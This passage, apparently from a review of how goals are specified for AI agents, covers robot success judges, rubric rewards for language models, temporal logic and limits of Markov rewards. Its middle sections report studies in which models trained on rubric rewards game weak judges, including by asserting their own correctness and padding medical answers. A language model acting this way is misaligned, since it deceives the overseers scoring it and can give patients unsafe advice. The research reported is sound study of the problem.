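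DECSTR then picks one of the generated configurations and, as *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) puts it, commits to bringing it about. If the attempt fails, the agent can pick another. It followed 89% of instructions on the first attempt and 99% within five. Each sentence yields a set of configurations, so users can also combine sentences. "And" takes the overlap of two sets, "or" joins them, and "not" takes everything outside a set. On random combinations, the agent succeeded 74% of the time on the first attempt and 94% within five.

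For comparison with DECSTR, Akakzia and colleagues trained a similar agent that took the sentence itself as its goal. It followed 76% of the instructions, and further attempts did not help, because it could always move blocks together or apart but never learned to stack them. They also repeated 50 times each instruction that this agent could follow. It ended in an average of 4.2 different configurations per instruction, while DECSTR ended in 17.1 on the same instructions.

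DECSTR's method has some of the same limits as logical rules. Someone has to choose the nine facts in advance, and each generated configuration specifies all nine, including those the instruction leaves open. For example, "Get red above green" leaves the blue block free, but the agent still commits to a relation between blue and the others.

### Giving the policy the sentence

*Vision-language-action models* map camera images and a sentence to the robot's movements. The user can type anything, since nobody has to list the relevant facts first. But the goal set is only implicit in what the policy tends to do, so the user can't inspect it.

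*Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) measures task success separately from whether the robot acted on the right object and the right spatial relation. Both measures are useful because a robot asked to put the red cube beside the blue one could choose the right cube and location but drop the cube, or it could place the green cube there perfectly. A person or a program still has to judge the outcome.

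### Asking a model whether the robot succeeded

A *vision-language model* takes images and text and answers in text. Given the instruction and a recording of the attempt, it can test whether the attempt succeeded, whatever the task, without the new examples that a success classifier needs. Researchers already use these models to reward robots during training, filter data and compare policies.

Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, tested 13 judges on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. They scored each judge by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures it recognised, so guessing scores 50%. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77%. Judges did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but scored close to chance when it depended on physical contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. On assembly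 tasks of this kind, no judge scored above 60%.

When the evidence was ambiguous, the judges tended to report success and so accepted some failures. Longer reasoning did not correct this, although the detailed analysis covers only one model, Gemma-4-31B-it. A vote among the three best judges barely helped. Navasardyan and colleagues improved results somewhat more by having Gemini first select the part of the image needed to judge the outcome, then judge only that part. Gemini's average rose from 77.3% to 79.7%, with 223 verdicts corrected and 160 correct ones made wrong.

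Training a judge specifically for robots helps mainly on familiar data. *Guardian* (2025) reports that its judge recognised 91% of successful attempts and 76% of failed ones in the developers' own tests, a balanced accuracy of 83.5%. In FailBench, the same judge averaged 63%. It scored 85% and 74% on two sources from its developers' benchmarks, but about 50% on some of the others.

Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, found the same pattern with a newer judge. The table compares these results.

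| Judge | Test | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | FailBench, average over sources | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | FailBench, contact-rich assembly | 60% |
| Guardian | FailBench, average over sources | 63% |
| RoboJev | Robot familiar from its training | 95.2% |
| RoboJev | Unfamiliar laboratories and robots | 78.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same robot familiar to RoboJev | 93.3% |

Training on robot data raised RoboJev's score on the familiar robot from 88.1% to 95.2%, but the original model did slightly better on unfamiliar robots, at 79.4%. GPT-6 Astra saw only four images of each attempt, while RoboJev saw at least ten, so the small difference in their scores may not reflect ability. Chen looked at the test sets while developing the model, which may make its results somewhat optimistic.

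In another of Chen's tests, a person labelled 200 videos that robot hobbyists and researchers had shared, and could not tell from 65 of them whether the robot had succeeded. No judge can determine this from a video that doesn't show enough of what happened. RoboJev agreed with the person on 93.3% of the other 135 videos.

Even a fairly accurate judge can be a poor source of rewards when success is rare. Suppose a robot succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, and the judge is as accurate as Guardian was in its developers' tests. It will accept about 9 of the successes and about 22 of the 90 failures, so roughly 70% of the attempts it rewards will be failures. As with a success classifier, training may then produce more of the failures that the judge accepts.

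### Scoring a text against a rubric

Many goals are qualities of a piece of work, such as a clear explanation or safe medical advice. The finished text is then the state, and the policy is the language model that writes it. A program can check a sum or run code, but it can't check in this way whether advice is safe. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how rubrics make reinforcement learning possible for such tasks. It adds that rubrics can also help where a program can check the final answer, because unsound reasoning can still produce a correct answer.

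Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a language model as follows:

1. For each question, another language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. These labels become weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
3. A judge, which is also a language model, checks every answer against every criterion. The result $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Pitfalls are worded so that avoiding one counts as meeting the criterion.
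4. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j}{\sum_{j} w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$.

5. Training makes answers that score above the average of their group more likely, and the others less likely.

Suppose a parent writes that their two-month-old baby has a fever, and a rubric scores the reply. The rubric gives 5 points for telling the parent to get medical care today, 3 for explaining how to take the baby's temperature, and 2 for advising regular feeds.

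| Answer | Care today (5) | Temperature (3) | Feeds (2) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Take her to a doctor now." | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: Explains temperature and feeding, and advises waiting until Monday | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C: Covers all three in 2,000 words, with a dangerous dose of medicine | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

Answers A and B get the same reward, although only A gives the most important advice. C is dangerous but gets full marks because no criterion mentions doses. Turning the score into a goal set doesn't solve the problem. All three answers succeed if success means a reward of at least 0.5, and only C succeeds if it means meeting every criterion.

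Gunjal and colleagues also had the judge read the whole rubric and give the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. This *implicit* scoring did best overall. Compared with training on ratings from a judge without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and of 7% on a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", worked less well than criteria written for each question.

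In a separate experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

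Rubrics lost most of their advantage over reference answers when the model writing them had no reference answer to work from. This kind of rubric therefore depends on someone already knowing one good answer, though other answers may also be acceptable. Removing the pitfalls from the rubric did not change the score, perhaps because models are bad at predicting which mistakes an answer will contain.

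In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini judged the answers both in training and in the HealthBench test, so some of the improvement may come from learning what this judge accepts. The multiple-choice result is better evidence of a real improvement because those questions have known answers.

### Answers that fool the judge

Later work by several of the same researchers shows how large this effect can be. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger judge, then had three leading models check the same answers against the same criteria. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured how much of this credit all three checkers rejected.

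With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both judges wrongly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied what it should have stated, or was only roughly on topic.

A model can also earn a high score simply by declaring its answer correct, as *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes. As a check, the paper required the judge to quote the text that supported each score, and removed the credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading. After 600 steps of training, all eight answers to a question received full marks for 41.2% of the questions, so the rubric scores gave no basis for choosing which of those answers a model should imitate.

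In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics. During training, its score from GPT-4o-mini on a separate test rose to 72%, while its score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell. Strictness could explain the stronger judge's lower scores, but not their decline while GPT-4o-mini's scores rose.

One proposed method drops a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. It scores all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria to keep the comparison fair. But if three criteria reward almost the same thing, dropping each independently with probability 0.5 removes all three only one time in eight, so another version drops similar criteria together.

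Ignoring half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Scores still declined, but more slowly. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5. To stop training before the decline, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest measuring how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble those it gives when it can read the rubric. This resemblance peaked at about the same time as the stronger judges' scores.

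### Criteria that leave something out

A perfect judge would still give answer C full marks, because it meets all three criteria. To test for this kind of failure, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained medical model's answers with those of the model they had trained using the stronger judge. The three leading models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness.

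One likely cause is that 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. Rubric writers can easily list facts that a good answer should contain, but they can't list every way an answer might mislead. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria it met fell slightly. This is a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once.

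Some methods aim to fill gaps in the criteria. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) split the total score into separate qualities and found that some fell systematically as the total rose. They compare answers on each quality separately, so that a quality with many criteria doesn't dominate. They also work out which qualities overall preferences between answers depend on, and add any that are missing. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair defects in the rubric before training, which can be combined with changes made during training.

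### The problem with adding up points

In the fever example, answer B makes up for its worst mistake by earning points elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that models learn to do this. After a small model, Qwen3-4B, was trained on medical rubrics with a weighted sum, its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6% to 32.1%. But its score on a separate set of criteria written by physicians, which test whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient, fell from 54.1% to 26.0%. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

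The incentive was visible before training, in a test of how edits to the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases changed the reward. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, a negligible drop given that rewording an answer changed the reward by about one point.

They propose putting the criteria into two to five groups and giving credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

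$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}.$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $W_k$ is their total weight, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise. A single 0 makes the product 0. If all three fever criteria were in one group, A and B would get nothing, but C would still get full marks. Each group therefore also has a *failure clause*, a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. A clause about unsafe doses would reduce C's reward to 0.

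With this change, the score on the physicians' criteria was 36.8% instead of 26.0%, and the score on the detailed criteria rose to 35.0%. Having the judge rate each answer against the whole list at once, as in Gunjal and colleagues' implicit version, worked about as well. Making answers 42% shorter hardly helped, which suggests length alone doesn't explain the decline.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to missing criteria, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up the criterion scores. Both explanations may be partly right. Grouping the criteria recovered more than a third of the loss without changing their content, but the model still did much worse than before training. The group scores are also still added together, so a long answer can fail one group and earn credit from the others.

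The damage varies between subjects. On writing tasks, including creative ones, training on a weighted sum improved the answers, and two judges without a rubric preferred the trained model almost every time. The researchers don't know why writing differs. Language models judged quality in all these studies, though Mahmoud and colleagues checked that their panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

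### Choosing a goal from concepts a model already has

A rubric defines a concept such as "good advice" by listing its parts, and the list may leave some out. But a model that has learned to predict large amounts of text already has some concept of good advice, or of a tidy room. Some alignment researchers therefore propose finding such a concept inside a trained model and making it the goal. Goals chosen this way are called *goals selected from learned knowledge*.

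An analogy is teaching an alien what kindness means. If you only show it examples, it may settle on a related idea, such as charity. If you could see what it was thinking, you could wait until it thought of kindness and say "that one".

The proposal takes different forms for different systems. Steve Byrnes's version is for agents that learn to estimate the value of their situation. The developer gets the agent to think about the chosen concept, records which parts of its network become active, and strengthens their connections to the value estimate. John Wentworth's version assumes that a network contains a general search process with a target, and replaces that target with the chosen concept. For an agent built around a language model, the developer can write the goal in words, and the model interprets them whenever the agent plans its next action.

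This could help with the vase and the lamp, which looked equally important in the examples of success. A model trained on text about many households has probably learned that a job done well leaves vases unbroken and that lamps don't matter, so the developer would not have to think of either one.

The main objection is that the model's concept may match the user's in familiar cases but not in unfamiliar ones. They might agree about every photograph of a tidy room but disagree about a room that a robot tidied by throwing away a child's drawings. Current methods for reading a network's concepts are too imperfect to rule this out, and the concept may change if the network keeps learning.

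Supporters accept that this can happen, but argue that concepts learned from broad data should carry over to new situations better than those learned from rewards for a limited set of examples. They also suggest starting with a modest goal, such as following instructions and accepting correction, so that developers don't have to identify a perfect concept of human welfare.

The experiments with rubrics offer some indirect evidence, because a rubric judge also relies on learned concepts when it decides whether an answer "explains the risks". Training produced many answers that a weak judge accepted but stronger models rejected. With a better judge, such answers were less common and their share did not grow, but they did not disappear. An agent that searches for outcomes matching a learned concept could similarly find ones that fit its version of the concept but not a more accurate one, and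 the results of physical actions may be harder to undo than a bad answer.

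## Which goals cannot be written as a set of end states?

The goals described so far are all tests of the state in which an attempt ends. Some instructions also restrict how the agent gets there, so one attempt can succeed and another fail although both end in exactly the same state. Suppose a robot delivers parcels to the lobby of an office building. Its user might add any of these requirements:

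- Call at the post room before the front desk (an order of events).
- Never enter the kitchen (a condition that must hold throughout).
- Keep to the same side of both corridors, whichever side that is (a manner of acting).
- Use each of the two lifts for half of your deliveries (a proportion over many occasions).
- Always be able to get back to your charger, even if you don't go there (what the agent could have done).

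A photograph of the parcel in the lobby doesn't show whether the robot met any of these requirements. A recording of the delivery would show whether it met the ones about order, the kitchen and the corridors. But the recording can't show how the robot divides its deliveries between the lifts, or whether it could have returned to its charger from a room where it never tried to do so.

### Adding memory to the state

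The standard repair is to make the state carry the record. For the kitchen, one extra variable $k$ is enough. It starts at 0, changes to 1 if the robot enters the kitchen, and never changes back:

$$k_{t+1} = \max\left(k_t,\ \text{kitchen}(s_{t+1})\right),$$

where $\text{kitchen}(s)$ is 1 if the robot is in the kitchen in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. The goal is now the partial assignment "parcel in the lobby, $k = 0$", which is an ordinary set of end states. The methods for such sets apply again. For example, hindsight relabelling can use a delivery that went through the kitchen as practice for the goal "parcel in the lobby, $k = 1$".

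The agent often has to see the new variable too. A robot in the hall should head for the post room if it hasn't been there yet and for the front desk if it has, and it can't work out which from its position alone.

Adding variables to the state enlarges the state space. The kitchen variable doubles the number of states. Visiting five rooms in a fixed order requires a counter with six values, while visiting them in any order requires $2^5 = 32$ combinations. A few requirements, such as entering the hall exactly as often as the kitchen in an attempt of any length, need a counter with no upper limit.

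### Temporal logic and reward machines

Designers don't have to invent these variables by hand. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a language for statements about sequences of states. Its basic statements, such as "the robot is in the kitchen", are true or false in a single state. The language combines them with "and", "or", "not" and four operators about time:

- $\mathsf{X}\,p$ means that $p$ is true at the next step.
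- $\mathsf{F}\,p$ means that $p$ is true now or at some later step.
- $\mathsf{G}\,p$ means that $p$ is true now and at every later step.
- $p\,\mathsf{U}\,q$ means that $q$ becomes true at some step and $p$ is true at every step before that.

If "lobby" means that the parcel has arrived there, the delivery goal is $\neg\text{kitchen}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{lobby}$, which allows the robot to enter the kitchen after the delivery. The stricter formula $\mathsf{F}\,\text{lobby} \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{kitchen}$ forbids the kitchen at all times, so no finite recording can prove success, because the robot might still enter the kitchen later. Even with the variable $k$, someone has to decide when the attempt is over.

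A program can translate a formula into an *automaton*, a machine that reads an attempt one state at a time and moves between a few states of its own. The automaton for the first formula has three states, "on the way", "delivered" and "failed". It starts in "on the way" and switches to "failed" if the robot enters the kitchen or to "delivered" if the parcel arrives. It then stays in that state. The automaton's state is the memory the agent needs, and the attempt succeeds if the automaton reaches "delivered".

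A *reward machine*, which Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, is an automaton with rewards attached. The designer could attach a reward of 1 to the switch from "on the way" to "delivered" and 0 to every other switch. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that an LTL formula specifies what should happen, whereas a reward machine gives a procedure for rewarding it. Reward machines can describe the same patterns as regular expressions, the notation programmers use to search text, but unlike LTL, they can't express requirements on infinite sequences.

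A patrol is a requirement of this kind. Qiu, Mao and Zhu (2023), in *Instructing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Agents with Temporal Logic Objectives*, give the example of a robot that must go back and forth between yellow and white zones for ever and never touch a red one:

$$\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}(\text{yellow} \wedge \mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{F}\,\text{white}) \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{red}.$$

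The corresponding machine is a *Büchi automaton*. Some of its states are accepting, and an attempt succeeds if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Memory still helps, but because a patrol has no end state, it gives the agent a set of states to keep returning to.

### Steering a goal-conditioned agent with formulas

Qiu and colleagues used formulas to direct an agent that had only learned to reach one simple goal at a time, such as a zone of a given colour. While it trained, another network learned to estimate how likely the agent was to get from one goal to another. Given a new formula, their program works as follows:

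1. It translates the formula into a Büchi automaton and treats the automaton as a map, on which each link requires the agent to reach some goal.
2. It gives each link the weight $-\log V$, where $V$ is the estimated chance that the agent succeeds at that link.
3. It finds the path with the smallest total weight to an accepting state and, for endless tasks, a loop back to that state.
4. The agent pursues the goals on this path one after another.

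Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the path with the lowest total weight is the one most likely to succeed. A path whose links have chances of 0.9 and 0.8 succeeds 72% of the time and has a weight of 0.33. A path with chances of 0.99 and 0.5 has an easier first link but succeeds less than half the time and has a weight of 0.70.

The agent never trained to avoid anything. If its estimated chance of reaching a forbidden zone rises above 0.85, the program combines a move away from the zone with a move towards the goal.

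The table compares this method with LTL2Action, an earlier agent that takes the formula itself as input and trains on many random formulas. Both agents ran in two simulated worlds, a grid of letters and a floor with coloured zones.

| Task | Qiu and colleagues | LTL2Action |
|---|---|---|
| Letters: several sequences, each in its own order | 99.6% | 66.1% |
| Letters: the same with longer sequences | 98.6% | 47.7% |
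| Zones: reach two in order, avoiding one at each stage | 95.8% | 93.4% |
| Zones: a version with an extra zone to avoid | 92.8% | 34.2% |
| Zones: reach four in order | 92.6% | 6.0% |

The two methods performed almost equally on the first zone task, which resembled LTL2Action's training. The large differences on the other zone tasks come from formulas unlike those LTL2Action was trained on. Planning over simple goals avoids this problem because the agent never has to interpret a formula.

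*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) improved the handling of forbidden zones with GenZ-LTL, an agent that trains on pairs of a target and a list of things to avoid. Training gives avoidance priority over progress, because a single violation can make the formula impossible to satisfy. If the agent can't reach a target in time, it switches to another that the automaton allows.

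On four complex zone tasks, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 98% of attempts and broke a prohibition in 1%, while Qiu and colleagues' older method succeeded in 70% and broke one in 9%. Both methods were also tested on three "endless" tasks in the same world, where each attempt lasted ten times as long as a training attempt. GenZ-LTL broke the prohibition in 7%, 3% and 3% of attempts on these tasks, compared with 37%, 40% and 14% for the older method.

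GenZ-LTL handles one target at a time, so it can make a choice that rules out a later step and fail at a task that was possible. Both methods also need a program that determines which basic statements are true, as do the logical rules on single states.

### A task as a set of acceptable policies

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can express without adding memory, using only a *Markov reward*, which depends on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. They described a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of individual attempts. For each kind, they proved that some tasks have no Markov reward.

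A set of acceptable policies is the kind of task closest to a goal set, but its members are ways of behaving instead of states. The user is equally happy with any of them. A reward function expresses the task if every acceptable policy earns the same expected total reward from the start and every other policy earns less. Abel and colleagues considered only policies that always take the same action in the same state.

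Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state. Swapping the names of the actions in one state turns this into the requirement to keep to the same side of both corridors. Write LR for the policy that keeps left in the first corridor and right in the second. The acceptable policies are LL and RR. Each policy's total is one reward from the first corridor plus one from the second, so

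$$V(\text{LL}) + V(\text{RR}) = V(\text{LR}) + V(\text{RL}),$$

because both sides contain each of the four rewards exactly once. If LL and RR both earned more than LR and RL, the left side would be larger. No choice of rewards can therefore express the task. The reward for keeping right in the second corridor can't depend on what the robot did in the first.

Four policies form 15 non-empty sets. Markov rewards can express nine of them, those in which the acceptable choices in one corridor don't depend on the choice made in the other. Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker standard, which lets acceptable policies earn different amounts of reward as long as they all earn more than the unacceptable ones. This adds the four sets with three policies but still excludes {LL, RR} and {LR, RL}. Their paper also gives a more natural example of a goal that Markov rewards can't express, which is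 "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

### Finding a reward when one exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It relies on the fact that a policy's expected total is a weighted sum of the rewards,

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a),$$

where $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ is how often policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. The steps are:

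1. List the *fringe*, which is every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state.
2. Compute $\rho_\pi$ for all acceptable and fringe policies.
3. Require that all acceptable policies have the same value and that each fringe policy has a value lower by at least $\epsilon$.
4. Use linear programming, a standard method for problems of this form, to find the rewards that make $\epsilon$ as large as possible. If $\epsilon$ is above 0, these rewards express the task. Otherwise no Markov reward does.

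The algorithm can ignore the other policies because improving any unacceptable policy one state at a time eventually leads to the best policy, which is acceptable. That path must cross the fringe, so some policy on the fringe is at least as good as the starting one. This saves a lot of work, since ten states and four actions give more than a million policies, while a single acceptable policy has only 30 neighbours.

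For the corridors, LR and RL are the fringe. The algorithm requires each to be worth at least $\epsilon$ less than LL, and LL to equal RR. These constraints and the equation above force $\epsilon$ to be 0 or less, so the algorithm reports that no reward exists.

Abel and colleagues tested random tasks in very small worlds, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition, some tasks could not be expressed with a reward, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so the designer needs to know where the agent will act.

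A designer who needs only one acceptable policy can avoid the problem by rewarding the robot for keeping left. This has the same drawback as naming a single end state. If a cart blocks the left side of one corridor, this reward does not favor keeping right in both corridors over switching sides halfway.

Adding memory solves the problem in this example. If the state records which side the robot used in the first corridor, the designer can reward the robot for using the same side in the second. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that rewards could depend on history, but point out that the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length.

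### Where memory is not enough

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) set a stricter standard by requiring a reward to rank all policies as the user would. Learning rarely finds the best policy in a complex world, they argue, so the ranking of the others matters. They examined three classes of task and found that Markov rewards can't express most of the tasks in each class. Memory helps with some of these tasks more than others.

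One class of these goals involves attitudes to risk. A user might prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Ordinary decision theory represents this preference by replacing each total with a number that grows more slowly, such as its square root, which makes the safe option worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that changing a Markov reward can't have the same effect in general. For the usual discount factors, if two rewards put all conceivable attempts in the same order, their totals differ only in scale and starting point. But if attempts end, the designer can express the preference by adding a running total of points to the state and giving its square root as the reward at the end.

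Another class of goals combines several objectives. Skalse and Abate prove that if some Markov reward ranks policies correctly for such a goal, so does a weighted sum of the objectives' separate rewards. Suppose two floors of the building need parcels, and the user wants the worse-served floor to receive as many as possible on average.

| Plan | Floor 1 | Floor 2 | Worse-served floor |
|---|---|---|---|
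| A: serve only floor 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B: serve only floor 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C: serve both each day | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D: toss a coin each day between A and B | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The user ranks D first. But the expected score of D is halfway between the scores of A and B, so it can't be higher than both. This is true however the designer scores a day's work, even if the score depends on everything that happened that day. Memory doesn't help because the user's requirement is about the average over days, and each day under D looks like a day under A or B.

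LTL has the same limit. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses an LTL formula to rank policies by the formula's average result over each policy's possible histories. If the formula is true or false of each history, this average is the probability that the policy satisfies it, so choosing between two plans by coin toss again gives a probability between theirs.

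If we treat 100 deliveries as one attempt, we can write the requirement to use each lift for half of them as a set of end states, those in which each lift has a count of 50. This is enough if the user wants equal wear on the lifts. But a security robot that should choose unpredictably between two routes could meet the same count by strictly alternating, and a burglar would soon notice the pattern. Any sequence of routes could come from random choice or a fixed plan, so no test of the sequence can establish that the robot is unpredictable.

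The third class contains what Skalse and Abate call *modal* tasks, which depend on what is possible. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". Suppose two buildings differ only in whether a certain door locks behind the robot. If the robot goes through and never tries to return, its history is the same in both buildings, but it has broken the instruction only in the one where the door locks. Skalse and Abate prove that a modal task has an equivalent ordinary reward in any one known environment, but that a single reward can work in every environment only if the task doesn't really depend on what is possible.

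With a map of the building, a program can work out which rooms have a route back to the charger and add this information to the state as a variable. The instruction then becomes a condition that must hold throughout, like staying out of the kitchen. In an unfamiliar building, the robot would have to learn the map first. LTL doesn't help here because it describes only what actually happens, though related logics, such as computation tree logic, can also describe what could happen. Skalse and Abate note that work on avoiding side effects fits naturally into this class.

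These results show limits on what a designer can express with one reward function, but agents may still be able to learn the tasks. Skalse and Abate list special-purpose algorithms for tasks in all three classes.

### What people's own goals contain

*Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning* (Davidson and Gureckis, 2024) argues that reducing every goal to future reward seems insufficient for people who give goals to machines. Still, people may seldom want anything more than an end state. *Goals as reward-producing programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about goals that go beyond end states. In its experiment, participants explored a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and invented a single-player game with scoring rules.

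Davidson and colleagues translated 98 of these games by hand into short programs. Each program takes a recording of someone playing and returns a score. The programming language has words for relations between objects, such as "on" and "in", and relations in time, such as "then" and "until". To run a program, the researchers turn it into an automaton, modelled on reward machines, that tracks the player's progress through the recording.

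In one of the games, the player throws a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. A player who walked over and put the block on the desk would leave the room in the same state but score nothing. Scoring depends on the order of events, how the player acts, and a condition that must hold throughout, and an automaton can check all three.

Davidson and colleagues counted 126 different structures in the programs, ignoring which objects they involved. The five most common made up 47.5% of all uses, but 63 appeared only once. A short fixed list of goal types would therefore cover much of what these people invented but miss many unusual requirements. A language that lets users combine parts, as LTL also does, is better suited to those requirements.

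The experiment probably overstates how well programs can capture human goals. The researchers required every game to have a scoring system, and excluded six games as unclear or underspecified and two more as too complex. The experiment is also weak evidence of how often everyday goals involve order or manner, since games tend to have rules about both. Davidson and colleagues doubt that goals such as "I want to do well in school" have an obvious program. They suggest representing such a goal by a probability distribution over many programs, because people may mean different things by the same words.

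## What does an agent do with the choices its goal leaves open?

A goal set determines which end states count as success, and the agent chooses among them. Unless the designer adds another criterion, the agent chooses whichever is easiest to reach.

In the cup world, suppose the cup and gripper start at place 9 and the user asks for "cup on the table". The vase stands beside place 6. Carrying the cup past it at full speed reaches place 4 in five moves but knocks the vase over and breaks it, while the safe route takes seven moves. All 80 states with the cup on the table count equally, including the 40 with a broken vase. If the agent gets a reward of −1 for each step after which the success test fails, the total is −4 for the fast route and −6 for the safe one, so a well-trained agent breaks the vase. An agent that heads for the nearest member of the goal set also breaks it, because the nearest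 member is a state with a broken vase.

If the vase stood at place 10, out of the way, it would stay intact. The agent may change a variable that the goal doesn't mention if doing so makes the goal easier to reach, and the user may not know in advance which variables those are.

### The same omission helps and harms

Leaving variables out of the goal also helped the robot arms of Vélez García and colleagues to learn. But a query for "cup at place 4" leaves out both the gripper and the vase, and the learning algorithm cannot tell whether an omitted variable is a nuisance variable or something the user forgot to mention.

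Hindsight relabelling adds to the problem. If a practice attempt smashes the vase and leaves the cup at place 4, the algorithm stores it as a perfect example of reaching "cup at place 4". The attempt is also shorter than a careful one, so the agent learns to prefer it.

Specifying a complete goal state with the vase intact would have protected the vase, but it would also have fixed everything else. Success rates don't measure what the user loses by giving up this protection. In OGBench's one-cube task, an arm could knock over everything else in the room and still score 100%. Such side effects don't matter in a puzzle like a Rubik's cube, where a program that makes a white cross may scramble the other stickers.

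### Stated and unstated values that share resources

The agent breaks the vase because the vase happens to be in its way. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe conditions under which an incomplete objective always eventually causes harm, whatever route the agent takes.

In their model, a state consists of $L$ attributes, and the user's utility $U$ rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. The user gives a robot an objective that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step to increase this objective.

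Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designer tells the system to increase only revenue and engagement. The table shows this case with invented starting values and the assumption that no attribute can fall below 0.

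| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Stated objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designer gains at first, then loses more than they gained. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles in a final state, every attribute the goal omits is at its minimum. If one of them were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise one the goal includes.

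That alone need not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. They therefore prove a stronger theorem about when the loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, this happens if pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad for the user, and if an attribute the goal doesn't mention can fall far enough. Diminishing returns are a typical cause, since each additional unit of revenue is worth less relative to the resources it takes.

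The argument depends on these assumptions:

- The user cares about every attribute in the model, so it contains no nuisance variables.
- All attributes draw on the same resources, so lowering any one of them leaves room to raise any other.
- The stated objective rises whenever one of its attributes rises, without limit.
- The robot eventually gets as close as possible to the highest value it can achieve.

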